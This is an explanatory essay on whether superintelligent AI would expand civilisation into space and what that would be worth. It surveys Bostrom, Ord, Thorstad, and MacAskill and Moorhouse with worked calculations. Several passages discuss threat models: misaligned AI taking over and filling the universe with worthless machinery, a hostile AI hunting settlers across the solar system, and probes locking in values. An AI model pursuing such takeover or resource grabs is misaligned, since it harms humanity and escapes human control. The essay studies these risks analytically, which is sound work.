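# Space expansion by advanced AI: whether it would happen, whether it would serve humanity, and what it would be worth

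## What settling space would involve and where AI enters

Space expansion is the spread of Earth-originating civilisation, or of its machines, beyond Earth, first through the solar system and perhaps later to other stars and galaxies. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science and strategy. Some people who expect such a system also expect it to make travel to other stars practical. If one existed and did what people wanted, could it take humanity to other stars, and would it?

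In May 2019 a contributor who writes as Ruby posted a series of linked questions about settling space on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing reasoning and AI. The forum's topic page, *Space Exploration & Colonization*, lists several of them. One asked whether any obstacle to settling space is so hard that a superintelligent AI could not overcome it. Ruby reasoned that arguments for the great value of the far future assume that humanity will settle the stars. Humanity has to survive nearer dangers first, and one of the main ways to do so might be to build an aligned AI, meaning one that pursues what the people it answers to would endorse. Such an AI would then help with the settling, if that was what people really wanted. On this reasoning, the test of feasibility is what that AI could do, not what today's rockets can do. In *Why is it valuable to know whether space colonization is feasible?*,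 Ruby (2019) also gave a more modest reason to care, that settlements elsewhere might serve as a backup if catastrophe struck Earth.

The 2019 question is about the ability to settle space and assumes the desire to do so. Much of the disagreement is about what it leaves open: which people the AI answers to, whether they would choose expansion at all, and what they would send.

### How much there is, and how much of it anyone could reach

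Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, sets out the quantities as amounts of power, starting with the sunlight that falls on Earth.

| Source | Power (watts) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | – |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ | about 2 billion |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | about 100 billion |
| All galaxies within reach | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | about 1 billion |

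Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Human civilisation runs on roughly 12 trillion watts, less than a ten-thousandth of that amount. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a civilisation might send machines to other galaxies, puts the number of stars in the Milky Way at about 250 billion.

The last row of the table needs some explaining, because "within reach" is a matter of physics here and not only of engineering. Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Gravity holds our own small group of galaxies together, but everything outside the group recedes, so a traveller makes less and less headway against the map as time goes on. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) writes the distance that a craft covers, measured on today's map, as

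$$R = \int_{t_i}^{t_f} \frac{v}{a(t)}\,dt$$

where v is the craft's speed, the limits are the times of departure and arrival, and a(t) is the size of space at time t relative to its size now. Because a(t) grows at an accelerating rate, the integral approaches a ceiling however long the flight lasts. For light leaving Earth today, Ord puts that ceiling at 16.5 billion light years. The sphere inside it is the reachable universe (Ord's own term is "affectable"), and it holds about 20 billion galaxies with somewhere between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. These are fewer than 5 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can now observe. An independent calculation in *A Map of the Universe* agrees that many visible galaxies lie beyond the range of any signal or rocket, and its count of about 2 × 10²¹ stars within range sits near the bottom of Ord's span.

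Spacecraft would reach less of the universe than light could. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a fleet limited to a tenth of light speed could reach only about a thousandth of the matter that light could. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies and assume that probes slow down as space expands. They estimate that probes launched at 99 per cent of light speed could reach about 4 billion galaxies. The published counts therefore differ by a factor of about five, which matters little to any argument in this area. A mistake about the cosmology would matter more. Ord warns that the limits may not hold at all if the expansion turns out not to be accelerating.

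The cosmic endowment is the share of the universe's resources that Earth-originating civilisation could ever reach and use. It is smaller than the contents of the reachable universe, because slow craft never get to the edge and stars burn fuel before anyone arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the value lost while those resources go unused "astronomical waste".

### From a base on Mars to a planet as raw material

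"Planetary scale" can refer to very different undertakings, the most modest of which is living on a planet. According to *Space governance*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the air on Mars has about 1 per cent of the density of Earth's, the surface gets around 50 times the radiation, and the soil is toxic to people and would need cleaning before it could grow crops. A first base would depend on Earth for parts, fuel and people. The profile treats self-sufficiency as the critical threshold, because only a settlement that could sustain itself could help humanity recover from a disaster on Earth.

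A second usage comes from the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much starlight they can harness. On that scale, a planetary civilisation can harness all the sunlight that reaches its planet, and humanity is far from doing so.

A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. Because the collectors fly independently, the swarm needs no great structural strength and its builders could use ordinary materials, but they would need an enormous quantity. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, the material comes from taking Mercury apart.

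These projects are difficult for different reasons, so the larger ones are not necessarily harder. Settling Mars is difficult mostly because human bodies need air, food and shielding. Mining Mercury doesn't require anyone to live there, but it depends on whether machines can make more machines with no one present. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to automate any task that can be done at all. Anyone who grants that assumption may find mining Mercury, the larger project, easier to believe in than settling Mars.

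The self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, depends on the same assumption. It is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself, and other machines too, from material at its destination. An acorn does something similar with soil and sunlight. The design is attractive because a civilisation need only launch a small payload, which builds the rest on arrival.

### What AI would contribute

AI's most obvious contribution is research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They estimate that this would require research effort to grow about 10,000-fold over the decade, even after allowing for delays from physical experiments and equipment, and they project growth of at least ten billion-fold once AI matches human researchers.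 But it is uncertain how much progress the extra effort would produce, and they expect slower gains where experiments are slow or expensive. Interstellar flight looks like such a field, because even if a superintelligent designer simulated a probe very thoroughly, a test flight to the nearest stars would take years at any speed physics allows.

AI could also run the machines. Human labour has eventually limited output in every economy so far, because factories need people. If AI and dextrous robots could replace nearly all of that labour, factories could build more factories, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think output might then double every few years or even every few months. The case for replacing people is stronger away from Earth, where each worker would need a habitat. A probe orbiting another star would have to make its own decisions, because it could not wait years for an answer from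 Earth each time a drill jammed.

*Will we eventually be able to colonize other stars?* (2014), by Nick Beckstead of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reviews the feasibility of interstellar settlement. Beckstead considered the objections of several sceptics, including the science-fiction writer Charles Stross. He thought Stross's best points were about why anyone would spend so much and how large a population and industry a new civilisation needs. Yet even Stross thought settlement of the stars likely if people develop advanced AI and robotics. Beckstead found no major critique of feasibility that he had missed, and his interviews suggested that people who publish on the subject generally think interstellar settlement can be done. He acknowledged a weakness in this evidence, which is that perhaps only enthusiasts bother to write books and careful papers about it.

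Finally, somebody or something has to decide what the machines are for. A fast wave of self-copying probes would carry its instructions with it, and 80,000 Hours points out that the values and forms of government sent from Earth might stay fixed for an extraordinarily long time. This is usually called lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or a division of resources become very hard to change. With earlier transport, the passengers decided the purpose of the journey. Here an AI might write the instructions, interpret them on arrival and train its own successors, so deciding whose ends it serves is part of the engineering from the start.

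### Four ways to fail

The most obvious failure is that expansion never happens. Humanity might die out first, never acquire the means, or acquire them and stay home. An aligned AI could even recommend staying if it judged that expansion would not give people what they care about. Whether staying would then be a failure depends on whether expansion is worth having, which is disputed.

Needless delay is a partial failure that grows with the length of the wait. Ord estimates that the reachable universe loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, or roughly three galaxies, so a wait of a million years would put about 0.02 per cent of it out of reach. Delay is not needless if a civilisation waits in order to avoid a disaster or decide what to do, because it gains something in return for the lost galaxies.

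Expansion might also happen on schedule but serve ends nobody endorses. A misaligned AI, pursuing a goal its makers never meant to give it, could fill the reachable universe with machinery of no value to anyone. Humans could cause a similar outcome even if their AI did what they intended. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that almost every past society committed serious moral errors, such as slavery, and that a civilisation optimising the universe for its own values could spread its errors across space irreversibly. The people launching the probes would endorse their ends at the time, but perhaps neither they nor anyone else would after enough thought.

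The remaining failure is expansion that escapes control. As distance grows, the ability to govern a settlement declines much faster than the ability to reach it. Ord notes that once a craft travelling at nearly the speed of light passes the halfway mark to the edge of the reachable universe, neither it nor any message it sends can ever reach home. Even much nearer settlements can have only a limited number of exchanges with Earth. *A causal limit to communication* defines a "degree of conversation" between a colony and the home galaxy, and shows that it is finite for every system not gravitationally bound to our Local Group. A settlement's values may also drift until, as Ord remarks, one might be tempted to say that new civilisations had replaced the original. Control could also fail close to home, if one company or state built an industry in space that no one else could check.

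Escaping control is a separate problem from serving bad ends, though the two are easy to confuse. Probes that follow their instructions perfectly can still spread a moral mistake, and settlements that ignore every instruction from Earth might turn out fairly well.

### What would count as humanity arriving

"Humanity reaches the stars" may mean that people travel there in their own bodies. Physics barely permits this. *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* calculates that a traveller could nearly reach the most distant accessible galaxies in about 100 years of their own time, because clocks run slow on a ship close to light speed. But the journey would be difficult in practice. Armstrong and Sandberg observe that a ship with human couples, life support, a large database and an onboard factory would count as a von Neumann probe, since crew and ship can both reproduce. However, they note that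 it would weigh thousands of tons, accelerate poorly and bring many social problems. Computers tolerate much harsher acceleration than bodies do, and possibly longer journeys.

The phrase may instead mean that people's digital successors travel. These would be minds that run on computers, whether copied from particular people or newly made. 80,000 Hours expects biological humans to be absent from any fast wave of probes, and suggests that the probes might store human minds or run them. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that two grams of material storing data as densely as DNA could hold maps of the brain connections of a million people. But a map of a brain is not a working mind, and they also say that nobody knows the criteria for consciousness, biological or otherwise. Many people would not count the copies as people settling space if the copies felt nothing.

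Machines may instead travel with nobody aboard in any form, to gather energy, do science or hold territory for owners who stay behind. A probe that carries genetic information and grows human beings at its destination is a borderline case, because people would then live at another star without anyone having made the trip.

Much argument about settling space goes wrong by conflating sending machines with settling humans or digital minds. The engineering studies mostly concern machines and show that machines might get there, while the claims about enormous value mostly concern human or digital lives. Showing that a small probe can reach another galaxy does not show that a family can, or that a copied mind would have a life worth living there.

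### Who holds which view

Bostrom is the best-known source of the view that expansion is the main prize. On that view, the urgent task is to survive long enough to achieve it, which depends in large part on making AI safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse put more weight on who expands and under what rules. The 80,000 Hours profile, which holds that a future in space could be very good or very bad, takes a similar position, as does *The most important thing we'll ever do*. Others would reject or restrain expansion, some because they regard untouched nature as sacred and some because they fear what would spread. The EA Forum's reference entry *Space colonization* refers readers to Marko Kovic's 2021 work for the risks and reports that the few scientists who have examined interstellar settlement appear optimistic that it is feasible in the long run. Armstrong and Sandberg are firmly in this group, and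 Stross agrees only on the condition that advanced AI and robotics come first.

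## The view that expansion is the main prize and safe AI the way to it

The best-known case for treating expansion as the main prize is *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), a short article about what is lost by delaying it. Stars burn whether or not anybody uses their energy, and Bostrom argues that an advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives. Every year before settlement therefore wastes energy that could have supported them. He estimates the size of this loss, but concludes that people should put safety ahead of speed. The article hardly mentions AI, which becomes central only with the further premise that superintelligence may be both the greatest threat to survival and the most likely way to reach the stars.

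### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom bases his estimate on the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and takes it to contain about 10¹³ stars. It is a tiny part of the reachable universe. He chose it because the larger the region, the likelier it is that aliens will have settled some of it first. He then assumes that a civilisation could build a planet-sized computer at each star and use the star's energy to perform 10⁴² operations per second. Running one human mind would take about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer. This gives

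$$\frac{10^{13}\ \text{stars} \times 10^{42}\ \text{operations per second per star}}{10^{17}\ \text{operations per second per mind}} = 10^{38}\ \text{minds}$$

running at the same time. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss per second works out at about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom gives as about 10²⁹.

For readers who doubt that a computer could host a person, Bostrom supposes that 10¹⁰ biological humans could live around an average star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean over ten trillion fewer lives.

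These figures are rough, since the computing power per star comes from an unpublished manuscript and the two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵. Bostrom's argument requires only that the loss be huge, which it is on either estimate. To get from lives to value, he also assumes that most of the lives would be worth living, and that a life counts for as much whenever it happens and however many other happy people exist, though he thinks the conclusion survives moderate departures from this. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, also place most of the future's expected value or disvalue in scenarios with space settlement. They are hopeful on balance, but they don't assume that such a future would be better than none.

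Taken alone, this argument implies that settlement should begin as soon as possible, because bringing it forward by even one second would do more good than almost any charity could.

### Why safety beats speed

Bostrom replies that a civilisation can lose far more by never expanding into space than by expanding late. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

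He doesn't derive the figure, but a short calculation reproduces it. Suppose that the resources stay usable for L years, that civilisation reaches them with probability p, and that it gets roughly the same value from them each year. The expected value is then proportional to p × L. A delay of D years that raises the probability by one percentage point is worth accepting if

$$(p + 0.01)(L - D) > pL, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad D < \frac{0.01\,L}{p + 0.01}$$

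If L is one billion years and p is 99 per cent, the limit is 10 million years. If p is 50 per cent, the limit is nearly 20 million years, and a longer L raises it further. (At the rate Ord gives, galaxies moving out of reach would add a loss of only about 0.2 per cent over 10 million years.) On the same figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by about one part in a billion.

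This is why Bostrom tells utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, to replace "maximise expected utility" with "minimise existential risk". But the calculation doesn't show that waiting is safer, because a civilisation that postpones superintelligence stays exposed to nuclear war, engineered diseases and other threats to its survival. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these background dangers against the one-off danger of switching on a superintelligence. In Bostrom's later summary of the model, waiting stops being worthwhile once the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Binder was surprised at how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

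*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a single AI laboratory. During a pause, the laboratory avoids the risks of each new step in capability but still faces the danger from its existing systems. An extra month of pause is worthwhile if what the researchers learn reduces the later danger by more than the month adds. The simplest version of the comparison assumes that the laboratory then resumes exactly the path it would otherwise have followed, but in practice it may have more computing power by then and move faster.

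### If only existing people count

Bostrom's preference for safety depends on counting people who might never exist. On a person-affecting view, creating extra people has no value, and all that matters is what happens to those who exist or will exist anyway. If, in addition, nobody now alive will see the stars settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people alive in 2003, a loss Bostrom put in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. On these assumptions, existential risk is a very important problem, but it doesn't outrank everything else.

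He thought it overconfident, however, to give less than a 1 per cent chance that some people now alive will live long enough to benefit, perhaps through a breakthrough against ageing. If they could use vast resources to live billions of years of richer experience, without the value of each extra year falling much, even a small chance of this would be worth an enormous amount to them. But they would have to survive until then, and people die during every year of delay. Someone who counts only existing people must therefore weigh the risk of death from old age against the risk of death in a catastrophe, and so has a reason to want speed that the total utilitarian lacks.

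More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, put numbers on the existing-people case. The benefits he counts are now longer and better lives, not settled galaxies. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, life expectancy would be roughly 1,400 years. If an immediate launch would kill everyone with probability x, it still lengthens the average life when

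$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on the medicine. If success added only 20 years of life, the same formula would put it at one-third.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also lets the risk shrink while people wait. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and k the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. In his simplest timing model, the best moment to launch comes when that risk has fallen to

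$$P = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + k}$$

If the starting risk is 50 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best plan is to wait about nine years and launch at a risk of about 19 per cent. If safety work removes nine-tenths a year, the best wait is about 20 months. If it removes only a hundredth, the best plan is to launch at once, because more people would die during the wait than the added safety would save.

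The values in the 2003 article lead to a very different plan. If the starting risk is the same and falls by a tenth each year, a year's delay loses a billionth of the future, and nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime, the best wait is about 170 years. Adding an unrelated extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year shortens it to under 40 years. So even for someone who cares mainly about the far future, other dangers limit the wait far more than the starlight lost by waiting does.

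In Bostrom's fuller models, safety work goes fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their own work. The best policy in these models is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The old, the ill and the poor would generally gain from an earlier launch. A treatment for ageing that arrived without superintelligence would justify a longer wait. He also warns that a clumsy pause could backfire, for example by driving the work into military or secret programmes.

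The mathematician Olle Häggström, who at 58 thinks AI might kill him before he is 65, read the paper as mostly an argument for rushing. In *Full speed ahead* he calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could equally stand for the fraction of humanity expected to die. Under the formula behind the 97 per cent result, a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people would therefore be acceptable if the survivors each gained 1,400 years. Many people who might take the gamble for themselves would refuse to impose that outcome on others.

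*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't retract the 2003 conclusion, because it leaves out future generations by design. Bostrom had planned to analyse timing from their side too, but he wrote in a note to the online version that this work "might never get done". A reply in the discussion of the paper defends the narrower approach because concern for existing people may be one component of a more plausible mixed ethic. That approach is a reasonable way to study a hard problem, but it means the 97 per cent figure is not an all-things-considered verdict.

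### Settlement as insurance

Another argument for expansion, which doesn't depend on filling galaxies, is that a settlement could serve as a backup for Earth. Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, has long made this argument for settling Mars. Stranger's Guide's *Colonizing Mars* quotes him in 2015 on the "defensive reason" for doing so, "to ensure that the light of consciousness as we know it is not extinguished". His other main reason was the adventure. According to Deccan Herald's *The techno-futuristic philosophy behind Elon Musk's mania*, he calls settling Mars "life insurance". He recalled in CBS News' *Extended transcript* that his original plan was also meant to excite the public and, through the public, Congress, by landing a small greenhouse on Mars.

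In 2012 Musk discussed his plans for Mars with Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who was visiting the SpaceX factory. Magzter's *The Control Key* reports that Musk described Mars as a way to preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis answered, according to Gizmodo's retelling of a New York Times report, that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. Business Insider, drawing on the same report, describes Musk as dumbfounded. Musk later invested in DeepMind.

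Musk still treated Mars as a refuge. Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017), a summary of a Vanity Fair article, reports that he wanted a "bolt-hole" in case AI turned on humanity. According to the investor Peter Thiel's recollection, reported in UnHerd (2025), Musk came to believe in 2024 that the American government and "woke AI" would follow settlers to Mars. That worry concerns political influence more than extinction.

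Whatever the exact words in the factory, Hassabis's point limits what the insurance can cover. Let p be the chance per century that local causes destroy any one settlement, and c the chance of a disaster that reaches all of them. With n settlements that are otherwise independent, the chance of losing everyone in a century is

$$c + (1 - c)\,p^{\,n}$$

If c and p are both 10 per cent, humanity on one planet faces a 19 per cent risk. A second settlement cuts this to about 11 per cent, but further settlements can't bring it below 10 per cent. The risk of an asteroid strike belongs in p. Ord puts misaligned AI almost entirely in c, along with vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. Settling Mars might therefore be a sound precaution against many disasters but do little to reduce the risk from AI.

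### Whether the danger would ever end

The risk that remains matters because a long future has to survive it century after century. The philosopher David Thorstad builds his objection to the astronomical argument on this point. In *High risk, low reward* he begins with a simple model, due to Ord, in which every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then

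$$v\,\frac{1 - r}{r}$$

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the whole future is worth four present centuries, and at 0.1 per cent it is worth nearly a thousand. If this century's risk is cut by a fraction f and later risks stay the same, the gain is f × v, where v is the value of one century like the present. The gain does not depend on the risk per century, r, because a higher r means there is more risk to remove but makes the future worth less, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even eliminating this century's risk would therefore be worth no more than one extra century like the present.

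Expansion would put more people in later centuries, so Thorstad also tries values that grow with the square of time. At a steady 20 per cent risk per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. If value grows with the cube of time, roughly what settlers could achieve by spreading outwards at a steady speed, the figure rises to about 60. Both figures are small compared with Bostrom's.

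Digital minds change the comparison. Bostrom's figures imply 10²⁵ of them around a single star, about 10¹⁵ times the number of people alive today. A civilisation that needed ten centuries to build such a system around the Sun, with a 20 per cent risk in each, would have about an 11 per cent chance of completing it. One century of the result would make even that chance worth some hundred trillion present centuries. Biological settlers have no such shortcut, because Bostrom's 10¹⁰ people per star is close to Earth's present population. So the strength of Thorstad's objection depends on whether minds on that scale are possible and count as people do. (He treats very fast growth in an appendix.)

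He thinks the best option for defenders of the astronomical argument is to claim that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", meaning that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The table uses his figures for the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming that risk is 20 per cent per century until the perils end. Values are given as multiples of the value of the present century.

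| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 per cent | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 per cent | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

For this view to hold, the period of high risk must end soon and the risk after it must be tiny. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20 per cent chance of death on each day of one weekend with a person who faces it every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

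Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting humanity to become safe. He considers the hope that we will grow wiser too vague. Even if the world's nations united, he argues, existential risk would matter at most about twenty times more to their joint government than it does now to the largest countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety and so drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad answers that technology causes most of the feared risks, and that safety technology can add to them. For example, a system that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also deflect one towards it.

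Space settlement might also end the time of perils. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, challenges Thorstad's claim that settlement is unlikely to reduce the risk enough. He argues that distance makes war between planets slow and often pointless, and that a harmful idea or a hostile AI sent by radio can do harm only if somebody receives it. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons and deliberately cut off contact, perhaps guarded by their own superintelligence. Only a minority would have to survive for the future to be very large.

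The commenter titotal replied that a hostile AI would need no receiver, since an automated killer probe is easier to send than a colony. Settlements elsewhere in the solar system would also be more fragile than Earth, and today's spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thought that an attacker would need strange motives to pursue isolated settlers across the solar system, and that defenders who could see it coming might have the advantage. But as titotal also noted, an AI that wanted all available matter for computing would have an ordinary reason to pursue them. Rendall had also suggested that some settlements might survive losing modern technology, but this is hard to believe because, as the commenter Kai Williams pointed out, life on another planet would probably require technology at least as good as today's.

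A commenter named Arepo argued that a settlement would help even if it were not fully independent, as long as it could outlast a pandemic or a nuclear winter and then send people back to Earth. Jordan Stone argued that more settlements could mean more danger, because if any one of them could build a weapon that destroys everything, each new settlement adds another possible builder. With 1,000 settlements and a 0.1 per cent chance in each, the chance that at least one builds it is about 63 per cent.

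Of these arguments, titotal's most weakens the case for settlement as a defence against AI in particular, at least while everyone lives in one solar system. Rendall's is more persuasive across interstellar distances, but humanity would have to survive long enough to reach other stars.

The remaining candidate is aligned AI, which Thorstad explicitly sets aside as too large a subject for his paper. This case is decisive for the view that safe AI is the way to expand into space. An aligned AI that was powerful enough to hunt people down on other planets could presumably also prevent many disasters, and could bring risk down within decades instead of dozens of centuries. Stone doubts that this would be enough, because attack may beat defence at the limits of technology, and one hostile superintelligence could then destroy a galactic civilisation even if an aligned one was guarding it. If so,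 the aligned AI would have to stop anyone from building a hostile rival, and every new settlement would give it another place to watch.

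## The view that what spreads matters more than how far it spreads

In arguing for putting safety first, Bostrom assumes that a civilisation that survives and settles space will make good use of most of what it reaches. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues doubt this because they think people could settle every galaxy within range and still waste nearly all of what they reached through a moral mistake. Other writers, going back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, agree that reach alone doesn't determine whether expansion succeeds, but they think it might succeed even if machines went in our place, with no human aboard or in charge.

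### Surviving and flourishing

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the expected value of the long-term future as the product of two numbers. Surviving (S) is the probability of getting through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless, such as extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI. Flourishing (F) is the future's expected value if no such catastrophe happens, as a fraction of the value of the best future people could feasibly achieve.

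For illustration, he puts S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent, which are close to his own views. The future is then worth 8 per cent of the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Raising F to 100 per cent and leaving the risk unchanged would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to just 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

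The multiple of 36 comes from the expression

$$\frac{S(1-F)}{F(1-S)}$$

and it depends heavily on the two estimates. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement from the research organisation that published MacAskill's series, gives values from 1.9 to 9,801 for estimates that its authors consider reasonable. The expression exceeds one whenever S is larger than F. As MacAskill noted in a LessWrong discussion, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, an F of 10 per cent makes flourishing the larger problem at any existential risk below 90 per cent, though the argument weakens as the risk rises.

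The supplement adds that the worlds most likely to need saving from catastrophe may also have the least valuable futures if saved. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and an F of 19 per cent, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and an F of 1 per cent. If somebody's work averts a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world was badly run, so the expected F of the future they saved is 1.9 per cent, compared with an average of 10 per cent across the two cases.

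The arguments so far compare the size of the two problems but not how much anyone can do about them. Forethought concedes that if the case for working on flourishing fails, it is probably because people can do too little about it. A foundation can fund alignment research or protective equipment by itself, but rules for space or rights for AI systems require other people, and perhaps other countries, to agree.

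### How one mistake could waste a settled universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, explain why F might be so low. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, living on Earth or beyond as they choose, with peace, freedom and hardly any suffering among animals. They compare it with a "eutopia", a future at least 90 per cent as good as the best feasible one. If they are right, many futures that seem wonderful would be worse, even if guaranteed, than a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. They admit that this is not intuitively obvious. In a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse also warned against assuming that a future scoring a hundred-thousandth of the maximum would be barren, since it could be far better than today's world.

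The argument for this view is that a civilization might make serious moral mistakes that its inhabitants never notice. Settlers might own digital minds and use them as they pleased, as people do with software now. Because digital minds could vastly outnumber biological people, a mistake about their treatment would affect most of the population. Giving them full voting rights might also be a mistake if human values have some special importance, because a fast-growing digital population would soon control the government. Settlers could also be wrong about what makes a life good. If only conscious experience matters, filling a galaxy with people who lead rich lives of friendship and achievement would waste resources that could have supported much greater bliss. Filling it with blissful "happiness machines" instead would lose almost everything of value if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves.

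The way space is divided could itself be the mistake. If whoever arrives first keeps what they claim, a few people willing and able to grab resources might control nearly all of them. Dividing space equally, with little opportunity to trade, would give some galaxies to people who would squander them or use them to do harm. Some environmentalists, and some people who care most about preventing suffering, would regard any widespread settlement as a catastrophe and would rather keep most of the cosmos as a nature reserve, an outcome that others would consider catastrophic.

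Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how one flaw could matter so much. The value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 0.03$$

A future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, and one in a thousand scores above 0.48. Because the model multiplies its five factors, a future with four perfect factors and one at 0.05 scores only 0.05. The scores are low largely because the model assumes that the factors are independent. If wise civilisations got everything right and foolish ones got everything wrong, so that all five factors always took the same value, the average score would be one-sixth, more than five times as high as under independence. Someone who thinks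 that friendship can make up for a lack of diversity also has no reason to accept that the factors should be multiplied.

The essay then examines which moral views would make a great future easy to reach. The first view it considers is that value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. On this view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value, so how far people spread matters enormously. But a great future would also require the settlers to use most of the resources they reach in very nearly the best way.

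Someone might avoid this result by holding that value has a ceiling, and that a common-sense utopia already comes close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most views of this kind still make a great future hard to reach, for a different reason. If good and bad things count separately, each up to its own limit, then one star system's worth of misery could keep a future that fills the reachable universe from achieving even half of the possible value. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, so the civilisation would have to be almost free of bad lives. A great future is easy to reach only if goods and bads cancel out before the ceiling applies. Oddly, though, if a million galaxies of misery then exactly balanced a million galaxies of happiness, adding one happy star system would turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

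On views without a ceiling on value, much depends on how much better the best use of a galaxy is than an ordinary decent one. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it likely that a few uses are far better than nearly all the rest. They cite a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) instead recommend agnosticism. They mention informal polls in which people generally refused a 50/50 gamble between death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experience. If the best uses are only two or three times as good as typical ones, decent but unreflective settlers would achieve a large part of the possible value. How far they spread would then matter about as much as it does on the view in the previous section.

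### Why survival may be the wrong target

Bostrom later extended his advice to minimise existential risk from utilitarians to anyone trying to do good impartially, and he called the rule Maxipok. To show where it goes wrong, MacAskill and Assadi separate two effects that an action can have. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it. An action that changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ raises expected value by

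$$(P_1 - P_0)K_0 + P_1(K_1 - K_0)$$

The left-hand term is the gain from lower risk, and the right-hand term is the gain from a better future. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian control and the loss of cultural diversity would make civilisation permanently 5 per cent worse. If there are no other risks, the gain is 1 per cent of K₀ and the loss is 5 per cent of K₀, yet following maxipok would still mean choosing the world government.

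The rule would be sound if every likely future were either nearly worthless or nearly ideal, because people could then only improve the odds of a nearly ideal one. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Their most persuasive objection to it is that different groups might divide the galaxies among themselves. If one group used its 30 per cent share in the best way, and the other groups' uses were worth little by comparison, the future would be worth about 30 per cent of the maximum. The shares might reflect who held power when settlement began, so a small shift in power before then could have a permanent effect even if it prevented no catastrophe.

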